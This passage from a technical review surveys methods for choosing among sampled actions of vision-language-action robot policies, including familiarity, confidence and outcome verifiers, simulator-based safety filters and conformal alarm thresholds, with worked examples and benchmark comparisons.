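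Drawing more samples makes this mistake more likely. Rim grasps outnumber handle grasps in about 80% of draws of ten candidates and in more than 99.9% of draws of a hundred. Without selection, the policy sometimes executes a handle grasp by chance, and selection makes this less likely. Rosasco and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of KDPE, which is that an improbable sample may be the one that gets a robot out of an unfamiliar state.

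### Confidence and consistency

MG-Select, the method introduced in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ranks candidates by how much the inputs affect the policy's prediction. The policy runs once with everything and once with the instruction, the robot's joint readings or both masked out. Let $P_k$ be the normal distribution over the $k$-th action token and $Q_k$ the distribution with masked inputs. The score is

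$$C = \sum_{k \in \mathcal I} \mathrm{KL}(Q_k \,\Vert\, P_k), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

where $\mathcal I$ contains the first five tokens, which describe the broad shape of the movement. Candidates get different scores because each token's distribution depends on the tokens sampled before it. The divergence is large when the masked prediction is spread over many tokens and the normal one is concentrated on a few. It is therefore a measure of confidence more than of familiarity, and a policy can be confident about spilling the coffee.

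The method can run on an unmodified VLA, but it works better if engineers first fine-tune the policy with inputs randomly removed. On RoboCasa's 24 tasks, the method raised the success rate from 40.2% to 43.7% without this training and from 42.7% to 48.1% with it. Choosing the most probable of the sampled actions instead gave 46.8%. On a physical arm with familiar objects, the fine-tuned policy with selection succeeded in 46 of 96 trials, compared with 36 for the original policy, but this difference could still be due to chance.

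None of these scores takes account of what the robot was doing a moment earlier. A robot that executes half of each chunk can use the other half for this purpose. With 50 actions in a chunk and 25 executed, the 25 leftover actions cover the same moments as the first 25 of the next chunk. A consistency score is the negative distance between the two:

$$f(a) = -\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} \lVert a_j - a^{\text{old}}_{25+j} \rVert^2.$$

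This favours finishing the grasp the arm has already begun, and should reduce hesitation like π0's with the pen. *SteerAct* (2026) cites Bidirectional Decoding as an example of guided sampling that improves action chunking. Consistency can also be harmful, because if someone puts a glass in the arm's path between two queries, the candidate that swerves around it will have one of the lowest scores.

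### Sharpening the distribution

Instead of ranking samples, one can change the distribution they come from. Power sampling raises each probability to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales the results, so common behaviour becomes more common. This is the same as sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ for a single decision, but not for a sequence of decisions, because the power applies to the probability of the whole sequence.

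Suppose a policy starts with movement A 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each full sequence has probability 0.2. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, which has only one continuation. With $\alpha = 2$, lowering the temperature of the first decision gives A a probability of $0.36/(0.36+0.16) = 69\%$. Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences and renormalizing gives A only $3 \times 0.04/(3 \times 0.04 + 0.16) = 43\%$, so B becomes the more likely start.

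*Policy-Only Power Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Control* raises the probabilities of the policy's choices to a power but leaves the randomness of the surroundings unchanged, because sharpening both would also exaggerate the most common outcomes. It estimates the sharpened distribution from simulated or predicted runs several action chunks long. In simulated pick-and-place tasks outside the training conditions, the policy then succeeded more often and with fewer actions. The method needs a simulator or a predictive model to generate the runs, so it adds more to the system than a density score does.

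SCALE, from Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, draws only one sample but adjusts how random it is. For each token, it computes

$$u = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{low}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{high}}), \qquad \tau = \frac{T_0}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $p$ is the policy's prediction, $q_{\text{low}}$ puts almost all probability on the top token, $q_{\text{high}}$ treats all tokens equally, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $T_0$ its maximum. A confident policy therefore acts almost deterministically and an unsure one samples widely. Choi and colleagues describe $u$ as capturing both the spread of the prediction and the strength of its first choice. With these two references, however, the spread cancels out and $u$ depends only on the probability of the top token. SCALE also broadens the vision encoder's attention when uncertainty rises. On LIBERO-Long, the VLA OpenVLA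 went from 52.7% to 58.0% with the adjusted temperature and to 63.3% with both changes.

When the policy is unsure, SCALE does the opposite of TACO and samples from a wider distribution of movements. In one physical trial, the most probable movement took the arm straight into a bowl, while SCALE's wider sampling produced a higher path that cleared it. However, a wider distribution also contains more bad movements, and SCALE executes its one sample without checking it.

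### The same candidates under different scores

Separate experiments are hard to compare because the policies, tasks and candidates differ. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave the same candidates to several selection methods and to its own verifier, also called DIVER, which learns from successes and failures. The comparison used 32 candidates on LIBERO-Long and 16 on a set of 18 RoboCasa tasks.

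| Selection method | LIBERO-Long, π0 | LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | RoboCasa, π0 | RoboCasa, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 83.5% | 93.5% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| KDPE | 82.3% | 95.7% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| TACO | 85.0% | 95.7% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| MG-Select | 86.3% | 96.8% | 28.6% | 51.3% |
| DIVER | 89.3% | 97.5% | 38.1% | 54.7% |

Each test had 20 episodes per task, and the results are averages over three random seeds, for a total of 600 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 1,080 on RoboCasa. Two equally good methods using π0 would usually differ by less than about 4 points on either benchmark if all these episodes are independent, or by less than about 7 points if the three seeds mostly repeat the same outcomes.

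With π0, the three familiarity or confidence methods all differ from taking one sample by less than 4 points, including on RoboCasa, where MG-Select does worse. DIVER's gains of 5.8 and 5.9 points exceed the narrower margin but not the wider one. With π0.5 on RoboCasa, MG-Select gained 8.2 points and DIVER 11.6, both too large to attribute to chance. Park and colleagues chose DIVER's settings on that benchmark and policy, which may have helped it there.

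The comparison is less damaging to TACO than it looks, because Park and colleagues tested a different version. They used random network distillation instead of coin flips and trained it on the policy's own runs instead of the demonstrations. They weighted failed and successful runs equally, so an action typical of failed runs can score as familiar as one typical of successful runs. They also changed KDPE's kernel to compare entire chunks, the variant that had not helped Rosasco and colleagues, and replaced MG-Select's token probabilities with density estimates. The table is therefore weak evidence about the original methods, but better evidence that resemblance to the policy's usual behaviour is a poor guide to success.

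### Learning from outcomes

To train DIVER, Park and colleagues ran the frozen policy 30 times on each simulated task and labelled every step of a run with the run's final outcome. A small network then learned to distinguish steps of successful runs from steps of failed ones, using the policy's internal features. When both kinds of run have equal weight, the ideal score is

$$f(s,a) = \log \frac{\rho^+(s,a)}{\rho^-(s,a)},$$

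where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the frequencies of a state and action among successful and failed runs. In the coffee example, rim grasps make up 27% of successes and 87% of failures, so their score is $\log(0.27/0.87) \approx -1.2$. The handle scores about 2.4 and the body 0.6. This ranking puts the handle first even though it is only half as common as the rim.

Most moments in a run are uninformative because the candidates are nearly the same, as when the arm crosses empty space. DIVER therefore gives more weight in training to moments when the features of 32 sampled candidates are widely spread. When Park and colleagues followed the candidates to the end of the task from 500 simulated states, this spread had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the benefit of choosing the best candidate.

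The version without this weighting shows the effect of the outcome labels most clearly, because it uses the same features and training runs as the modified TACO. On RoboCasa it reached 34.9% with π0 and 50.6% with π0.5, compared with TACO's 32.7% and 43.9%. The weighting added a further 3.2 points with π0 and 4.1 with π0.5. On a physical arm with π0.5, DIVER completed 69 of 96 episodes, the unweighted version 63 and the policy alone 56.

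Learning from outcome labels, however, requires examples of failure. The verifier for the physical arm was trained on 160 runs, of which 66 failed. That is acceptable when a failure leaves a block beside a bowl, but an operator can't let a robot repeatedly spill hot coffee or collide with people to collect data for making it safer.

### Task success and safety

All the gains above are in task success. Yang and colleagues write that TACO improves "both task accuracy and safety" on the physical robot, but their evidence is a success rate. A robot could break a glass and still complete its task, and stopping in front of the glass would count as a failure.

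By the measures in this section's tables, a selection method that raised success from 50% to 60% of runs would be an improvement even if the share of runs with a collision rose from 2% to 4%. A method could also prevent collisions by removing erratic outliers, without completing more tasks. To detect either effect, experimenters would have to count collisions, excessive forces and spills in the same runs.

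With this selection rule, the robot executes the top-ranked candidate even when all the candidates are unfamiliar or dangerous. A later section derives a bound on how far best-of-N can move a robot from its base policy, but the bound does not solve this problem, because it limits only the change from the base policy's behaviour, which may itself be dangerous.

### Number of candidates, temperature and latency

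Four to eight candidates are a sensible start. With MG-Select on RoboCasa, success rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 48.1% with four, but was only 48.4% with 64. In Park and colleagues' test with π0 on LIBERO-Long, going from 4 to 32 candidates did not raise success with KDPE, but raised it from 84.0% to 89.3% with DIVER. More candidates are worth the time only if the score can tell good ones from bad ones. The candidates must also differ in ways that matter. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) points out that extra samples from one policy may be variants of the same failure, and describes a method that gets more variety by rewording the instruction.

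Flow-based policies need no temperature. For a policy that outputs tokens, the temperature should be high enough that the candidates differ but low enough that most of them are still competent. MG-Select samples at 0.5, which is a reasonable first setting. Choi and colleagues found that a fixed temperature of 1.0 lowered the success rate of π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0, from 91.2% to 84.3% on LIBERO, while OpenVLA's rose from 75.7% to 76.7%. The temperature therefore has to be tuned for each policy.

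Sampling takes far longer than scoring. Park and colleagues measured about 360 milliseconds to sample 16 chunks from π0 and 205 milliseconds from π0.5, but less than half a millisecond to score a chunk. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 18 centimetres in 360 milliseconds, so the robot may begin a movement chosen for a scene that has already changed. The delay is less of a problem with smaller policies. KDPE took 93 milliseconds in total for 100 candidates and 77 for one.

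An operator should test the score against two controls on the robot's own tasks. One is a random choice among the same candidates, which did about as well as a single sample in Park and colleagues' RoboCasa tests. The other is the least familiar candidate, which is best tried in simulation because it may be dangerous. If the most familiar candidate does no better than either control, the score is not helping, and sampling only one candidate would let the robot act on more recent images.

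## Choosing by predicted outcome among familiar actions

For the mug full of coffee, the rim grasp gets the highest familiarity score, although the handle is much safer. To pick the handle, the robot needs to predict what each grasp will lead to. But as in offline reinforcement learning, choosing the action with the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions that the data don't cover. Designers therefore have the robot choose the action with the best predicted outcome from among the familiar ones.

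### Why the highest prediction is often wrong

A value function estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the value is roughly the probability of success. Offline reinforcement learning often trains the function on logged steps by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor just below 1. The maximum covers every action possible in $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. An inflated value for one untried action raises the target for the step before it, and further updates spread the error to other states, as *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

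A verifier trained without this flaw can still choose badly. Suppose eight candidates would each succeed half the time, and the verifier's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for seven familiar candidates and 30 points for an unfamiliar one. The verifier then ranks the unfamiliar candidate highest about 41% of the time, instead of one time in eight. If that candidate's true success rate is only 30%, the verifier still ranks it highest about 19% of the time.

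### Subtracting a penalty for novelty

One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the novelty score $u$ from the predicted value:

$$a^\star = \arg\max_i \big[\hat Q(s,a_i) - \lambda\, u(s,a_i)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predicted success the robot gives up for familiarity. Suppose the robot's three candidates for the full mug are the rim, the handle and a scoop from below, which barely occurs in the data. The novelty score is $1/n$, where $n$ is the pseudo-count. The verifier predicts a 95% chance of no spill for the scoop, but the true chance is 10%.

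| Grasp | True chance of no spill | Predicted chance | $n$ | Score, $\lambda=0.1$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 20% | 0.30 | 60 | 0.298 | 0.283 | **−0.53** |
| Handle | 90% | 0.85 | 30 | 0.847 | **0.817** | −0.82 |
| Scoop | 10% | 0.95 | 2 | **0.900** | 0.450 | −24.05 |

When $\lambda$ is below about 0.21, the robot chooses the overrated scoop and usually spills the coffee. Between 0.21 and 33, it chooses the handle. Above 33, the penalty outweighs any difference in predicted outcome, so the robot goes back to picking the most common grasp.

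The safe range is wide here partly because a predicted probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much the verifier can overrate the scoop. A value function that predicts unbounded rewards could overrate it by any amount. The range also depends on the units of both scores, so an engineer who replaces either one has to tune $\lambda$ again.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use two such terms in a method called SVA. It executes the candidate with the highest

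$$\mu - \lambda_1 \sigma + \lambda_2 \log p,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of five value estimates, and $p$ is the share of the policy's samples that match the candidate. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 or 0.2 and $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 0.1.

One example shows how much can depend on the second weight, $\lambda_2$. The instruction mentioned an apple on a sofa but asked for a plate. Of the plans sampled from a vision-language model, 44% went to the sofa first and 6% went for the plate. The value function scored the plate plan at 0.29 and the sofa plan at −0.13. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the sofa plan's higher frequency gave it an advantage of only $0.1 \times \log 7 \approx 0.19$, less than the 0.42 gap in value, so the plate plan won. Ignoring the disagreement term, the mistaken sofa plan would have won if $\lambda_2$ had been above about 0.22.

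### Allowing only actions that the data support

The other remedy is a hard limit, under which the robot considers only actions that are likely given the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, fits a generative model $G$ to the logged actions and takes the maximum over samples from it:

$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a_i \sim G(\cdot \mid s)} Q(s,a_i).$$

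BCQ applies the same restriction to the maximum in the training target, which also keeps most untried actions out of the value estimates. This restriction prevents one kind of error but does not ensure improvement. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several such methods on data from a single behaviour policy, and none of the existing methods outperformed that policy.

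A verifier that ranks a VLA's own samples imposes the same kind of limit without a separate generative model, because the base policy already imitates the demonstrations. If the policy never samples the scoop, no error in the verifier can make the robot try it.

The limit loosens as the number of candidates grows. A movement with a 1% probability appears in about 8% of sets of eight candidates but 47% of sets of 64. A verifier that overrates this movement will therefore select it far more often with 64 candidates. A later section turns this into a bound on best-of-N. In an unfamiliar state, the limit offers little protection, because the policy's samples there are themselves extrapolations.

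Some methods also create candidates that the policy never sampled. RoboMonkey, described below, fits a Gaussian distribution to a few samples and draws new movements from it. Suppose half the samples pass a bottle 10 centimetres to the left and half pass it 10 centimetres to the right. The fitted distribution is centred on the bottle with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so 38% of the new candidates pass within 5 centimetres of the bottle.

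### How much better the best sample could be

Xie and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0.5 on 12 simulated tasks and measured pass@$k$, which is how often at least one of $k$ complete attempts at a task succeeds. The average rose from 33% with one attempt to 92% with 32. On cube stacking, the hardest task, it rose from 3% to 51%.

These figures show that the policies can do the tasks, but they overstate how much a verifier could help. Each attempt starts afresh, runs to the end and is judged by its outcome, whereas a verifier has to choose half a second of movement before seeing any result. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time through luck alone would have a pass@32 of 81%. The experiment in *Beyond Visual Quality* is closer to the verifier's situation, and there even a perfect choice among 16 candidates added only 9 points.

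SVA's actual gains were also much smaller than the pass@$k$ figures. On 12 RoboTwin tasks, it raised π0.5's success rate from 62.7% to 67.8%. On a physical two-armed robot, it raised the number of successes from 107 to 139 out of 250 trials, too large a difference to attribute to chance. To train SVA's value function, Xie and colleagues ran a tree search in a simulator. The search tried many candidate actions from saved states, let the policy continue from each, and averaged the results. A small vision-language model then learned to predict these averages.

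### Values, preferences and matching

The verifiers used with VLAs learn from different kinds of evidence, and several of them do not predict outcomes at all.

V-GPS, from *Steering Your Generalists* (2024), is a value function trained by offline reinforcement learning on a robot dataset. It takes the instruction as input and ranks actions sampled from a separate policy. Its designers wanted one value function to serve several policies, so it had to be robust to actions outside its training data. Its results have been mixed. In Xie and colleagues' RoboTwin tests, V-GPS raised π0.5's success rate by 2.0 points.

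Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, found that V-GPS made OpenVLA worse on SimplerEnv. They built their own verifier, a preference model with 7 billion parameters. For each logged state they sampled actions from OpenVLA, grouped similar ones, and compared the remaining actions in pairs. In each pair, the winner was the action closer to the one the demonstrator took. The verifier $R$ learned from 20 million of these comparisons, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

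$$P(a_i \text{ beats } a_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a_i) - R(a_j))}}.$$

This trains the verifier to score how close an action is to a demonstration rather than whether it works. On the empty counter, the low path was nine times as common as the arc, so it wins 90% of the pairs that compare the two. The plain model fits this with a score difference of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. The score therefore measures familiarity and ranks the arc lower, even though both movements always succeeded.

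Even so, RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's average success on four SimplerEnv tasks by 9 percentage points, to 47.5%. On a physical arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, success rose from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials for each method. Favouring actions close to a demonstration can help when a policy is imprecise and good movements are similar to one another. *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also treats actions closer to the demonstrated one as better, but uses a much smaller model to score them. The model also predicts the direction from a candidate towards the demonstrated action, which RoVer uses to generate more candidates.

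CoVer, from Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, is a contrastive model. It converts the images and instruction into one list of numbers, $f$, and an action sequence into another, $a$. Training raises the similarity $f_i \cdot a_i$ of pairs that belong together compared with mismatched pairs from the same batch of $B$ examples:

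$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(f_i \cdot a_j)}.$$

With enough data and an unrestricted score, the best contrastive score is $\log\big[p(a \mid o)/p(a)\big]$ plus a constant, where $o$ includes the instruction. It therefore measures how specific an action is to the situation. If low paths make up 90% of the actions on the counter and 30% of the whole dataset, their ratio is 3. If arcs make up 10% on the counter but only 1% overall, their ratio is 10, so arcs score higher.

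CoVer suits cases where the robot misunderstands an instruction. In one simulated task, policies often picked up a red cola can when asked for the blue Redbull can. At run time, CoVer uses a verifier to score five candidate actions for each of eight rewordings of the instruction. It selects the rewording with the best average score, then the best action for that rewording. With deliberately awkward instructions, this raised π0's success rate from 41.5% to 57.0% on four familiar SimplerEnv tasks, and from 29.7% to 61.0% on three tasks with unfamiliar objects and distractors. A single random rewording gave 42.3% and 28.7%, so rewording without the verifier made little difference. These tests don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the instruction and how much from choosing the action.

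CoVer learns only from successful demonstrations, as RoboMonkey and RoVer do. Neither an action's closeness to a demonstration nor its match with the instruction shows whether it will, for example, spill coffee.

### Using a verifier with a different policy

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues also paired RoboMonkey's verifier with π0, and success fell on six of their seven tasks. Xie and colleagues tried the same combination on the four familiar tasks and found an improvement.

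| Task | π0 alone, CoVer study | With RoboMonkey, CoVer study | π0 alone, SVA study | With RoboMonkey, SVA study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 48% | 0% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Eggplant in basket | 74% | 13% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| Spoon on towel | 27% | 10% | 23.6% | 29.6% |
| Stacking blocks | 17% | 7% | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Average | 41.5% | 7.5% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for the drop. RoboMonkey's verifier learned from OpenVLA's actions, which differ greatly from π0's. The verifier also scores single actions, while π0 outputs chunks, so choosing step by step can break up a coherent movement.

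Xie and colleagues got the opposite result using RoboMonkey's released verifier without retraining it for π0, so the first explanation isn't sufficient by itself. They averaged the verifier's scores over each chunk and executed part of a single chunk, which kept the movement intact. The CoVer study also used awkward instructions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the drop each one caused. A verifier that helped one policy may not help another, even on the same robot and tasks.

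Training the verifier on runs of the policy it will serve avoids much of this mismatch. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained small verifiers to estimate

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{recent history}, a;\ \text{base policy afterwards}).$$

The verifier was trained only on actions from the base policy, so it didn't have to extrapolate to another policy's behaviour. With 100 simulated runs per task and two candidates per query, the verifier raised π0.5's success on four LIBERO tasks from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing randomly between the candidates gave 77.5%. With 600 episodes per method, the gain over the unaided policy could be due to chance.

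The result was much stronger on a physical arm, which succeeded in 101 of 150 trials with the verifier and 67 without it. In the simulated tests, Hsieh and colleagues tried GPT-5 and GPT-6 as verifiers, but neither achieved a higher average success rate than the small model. Both were also slower, with a median of 27.7 seconds per query for GPT-5 and 7.4 seconds for GPT-6, while the small verifier's whole cycle took 0.72 seconds.

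### Preventing unsafe actions with a perfect predictor

All the results so far concern task success. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, asked whether choosing among a policy's samples can make a robot safer, and how good the predictor has to be. Working entirely in simulation, Bolla tested π0.5, π0-FAST and SmolVLA on LIBERO. Bolla also tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions, and on three RoboCasa tasks.

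An episode counted as unsafe if the robot pushed an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 millimetres, pressed on something with more than 200 newtons of force, hit itself, or tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The tilt limit was 30 degrees on the LIBERO-10 tasks, also known as LIBERO-Long. The safety rate is the share of episodes without a violation. π0.5 completed 88.0% of its LIBERO-10 episodes, but its safety rate on them was only 70.5%.

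Bolla first used the simulator itself as the predictor, so that every prediction was exact. At each decision the filter worked as follows:

1. Save the simulator's state and simulate the default chunk, the one the policy would have executed anyway, for half a second.
2. If it causes no violation, execute its first five actions.
3. Otherwise, simulate 15 more candidates and pick the one with the fewest violations.
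4. If all 16 are unsafe, also simulate two short fallback motions that lift the gripper, and use one if it causes fewer violations.

The filter raised the safety rate by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and by 30.8 points on RoboCasa, where most of the gain came from one task. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the safety rate rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%, so the safety gain did not come mainly from stopping the robot from working.

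Much of this gain did not require choosing among the policy's samples. Bolla ran the two parts of the filter separately for π0.5:

| Version of the filter | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallback motions | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Ranking only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Fallback motions only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |

Ranking candidate actions helps by itself, but adds little once the robot has a fallback. One reason is that the policy often generated no safe candidates. When the default action was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 had eliminated only about a quarter of such cases.

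More samples from the same policy mostly repeated its mistake. At 171 decisions where 64 candidates had failed, sampling another 64 produced a safe one in 6.4% of cases, while small systematic edits to the default chunk produced one in 76.6%. However, using these edits in place of the fallback motions did not raise the safety rate of whole episodes.

### Recognising danger without knowing what to do

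A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so Bolla replaced the simulator with learned safety critics, verifiers that estimate the probability that a candidate action will cause a violation within half a second. Bolla trained six critics on the simulated outcomes of all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions by one policy, then scored them in two ways.

Pooled AUROC compares every unsafe candidate with every safe one, including those from other situations. Within-decision AUROC compares only candidates from the same situation and averages the results over decisions that have both safe and unsafe candidates. A robot has to choose among the candidates in its current situation, so only within-decision AUROC measures the ability it needs.

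Pooled and within-decision AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose one of ten candidates is unsafe when the arm is in open space, and nine of ten are unsafe when it is beside a glass. A critic gives every candidate a danger score of 0.1 in open space and 0.9 beside the glass. Of the 100 pairs of an unsafe and a safe candidate, it ranks 81 correctly, 1 wrongly and 18 as ties. Ties count as half, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Its within-decision AUROC is 0.50, because it gives all candidates in the same place the same score.

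Bolla's critics came close to this extreme. The five that took the candidate as an input had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. The sixth used only the state and also reached 0.864, so knowing the action did not improve detection. Within a decision, the five had AUROCs of only 0.551 to 0.560. In contested decisions with an unsafe default, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

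Models that predict the future explicitly did little better. A learned model of how objects move had a within-decision AUROC of 0.571. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, led to a safe choice in 42% of 26 decisions, compared with 34% by chance. Using true images of the future instead of predicted ones would have raised this to 65%.

Bolla also kept the simulator but gave it slightly wrong object positions. With a median error of 2.35 millimetres on LIBERO-Spatial, it still detected unsafe defaults with an AUROC of 0.95, but the share of safe choices in contested decisions fell from 100% to 61%. In complete episodes, an error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10.

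Occasional large errors matter as well. One network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for objects unrelated to the task, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres, and its errors on the objects being handled were larger. Using its estimates preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than adding evenly spread errors with a similar median. Some safe and unsafe candidates may therefore differ by less than a robot's cameras can measure. Poor sensing can't fully explain the critics' poor rankings, though, because one critic received the exact positions and still ranked candidates near chance.

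Scarce training data is another possible cause. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) were contested, with both a safe and an unsafe candidate in the same state. Using more of the contested decisions improved ranking slightly, but giving the existing ones more weight did not measurably help. Bolla did not test DIVER, which concentrates training on moments when the candidates differ.

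The conclusion about learned critics therefore applies to critics trained on one policy with few informative examples. The filter is also far from practical because it needs a simulator that can restore a state exactly, and it is too slow. It took 5 to 8 seconds when the default was unsafe, while the robot executes only a quarter of a second of movement per decision. The test of ranking without fallbacks covered only π0.5.

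### Checks before relying on a verifier

A high pooled AUROC is not enough evidence that a verifier can choose among plausible actions. CoVer, for example, has a reported precision of 0.765 at distinguishing correct actions from randomly sampled ones, which is easier than ranking several plausible attempts at the same grasp.

To test a verifier directly, an engineer collects states from runs of the policy it will be used with. The engineer samples 16 candidate actions in each state, simulates them all, and keeps only the states where some turn out well and others badly. The engineer then computes the verifier's AUROC within each state and averages it across states. For states where the default action turned out badly, the engineer also compares how often the top-ranked candidate turns out well with how often a randomly chosen one does.

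This takes many simulations. Bolla's 56% came from 104 decisions and has a 95% interval of 47% to 64%. Halving that interval would take about 400 such decisions. At the rates in Bolla's data, finding them would mean simulating all the candidates at roughly 30,000 decisions. A first check that needs fewer simulations is to train a second verifier without the action as an input. If its pooled AUROC is just as high, the original verifier may have learned only which situations are dangerous.

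The verifier's training data should come from the same policy, chunk length and style of instruction as in deployment. The labels should describe the outcome that matters, since a verifier trained on task success may rank a candidate that spills the coffee above one that stops in time. Each time the policy is retrained, the engineer needs to collect new runs and repeat the ranking test, because the new policy's candidates may differ in ways the old data doesn't cover.

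## Rejecting every candidate: alarm thresholds and what the robot does next

In Bolla's simulations, when the default action was unsafe, often none of 64 candidates was safe either. A robot therefore needs a threshold for rejecting every candidate and a safe fallback.

A failure monitor is a program that scores a run in progress and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many recent monitors set this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a modest number of recorded runs.

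### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Suppose an operator is willing to interrupt at most 10% of the runs that would have gone well. The operator can set the threshold in four steps:

1. Run the robot on familiar tasks with the alarm switched off until 60 runs have succeeded. Keep these runs out of the data that train the score.
2. Record the novelty score at every query of the policy, and keep only the highest value from each run, its peak score.
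3. Sort the 60 peaks from smallest to largest.
4. With $n$ runs and a false-alarm target $\alpha$, take the peak at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 61 \times 0.9 \rceil = 55.$$

In deployment, the monitor raises the alarm whenever the score exceeds this 55th smallest peak, the conformal threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 60 recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 61. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the six highest, which has a probability of 6/61, or 9.8%. Using the 54th peak as the threshold would raise this to 7/61, or 11.5%, which is over the target. The argument holds for any score and any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 61 runs is equally likely.

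The threshold has to be based on each run's peak score because a single score above it triggers an alarm, even in a good run. If the operator used the 90th percentile of individual scores instead, a good run with 20 queries would have 20 chances to exceed it. If the scores were independent, 88% of such runs would trigger a false alarm.

A 10% false-alarm target needs at least 9 successful runs, a 5% target needs 19, and a 1% target needs 99. With fewer runs, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs. The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 60 runs the operator might have collected. For about nine sets in ten, the true false-alarm rate lies between 4% and 17%. Using the 58th peak instead of the 55th reduces the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% to about 5%, but the higher threshold misses more failures.

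The alarm threshold must be set on recorded runs that use the same selection method as the deployed robot. A robot that executes the most familiar of eight candidates has lower novelty scores than one that executes a single sample, so a threshold set on single-sample runs would be too high for it and would miss more failures.

Novelty scores often rise at predictable moments of a normal run, such as when the gripper closes. A constant threshold has to be above the highest of these rises, so it is too high the rest of the time. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies over the run, $\mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean score of successful runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. They choose the margin so that the intended share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish.

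### What the false-alarm bound leaves open

The bound does not guarantee that the monitor catches any failures. If the score were a random number, the threshold would stop about 10% of good runs and about 10% of failing ones, and the monitor would still meet its target.

The bound also stops holding when conditions change, because the new run is no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Xu and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most of their scores flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set on successful runs from the changed conditions worked better, but an operator can only collect such runs after noticing the change. In simulation, where the camera moved up by 10 centimetres during the run, thresholds from familiar runs still worked well.

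Even in familiar conditions, most of a monitor's alarms can be wrong when its false-alarm rate is only 10%. *SAFE* describes an alarm at level $\alpha$ as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail and the monitor catches 40 of them. It also stops 95 of the 950 good runs, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

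### Bounding misses with labelled failures

An operator who has recordings of failures can bound the miss rate instead. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the ranking argument to unsafe cases. Suppose the operator has 30 labelled failures and wants to miss at most 5% of similar ones. The rank is now $\lfloor 31 \times 0.05 \rfloor = 1$, so the monitor raises the alarm at or above the lowest of the 30 failure peaks. It misses a new failure only if that failure's peak is lower than all 30, which happens with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. A 5% target requires at least 19 labelled failures.

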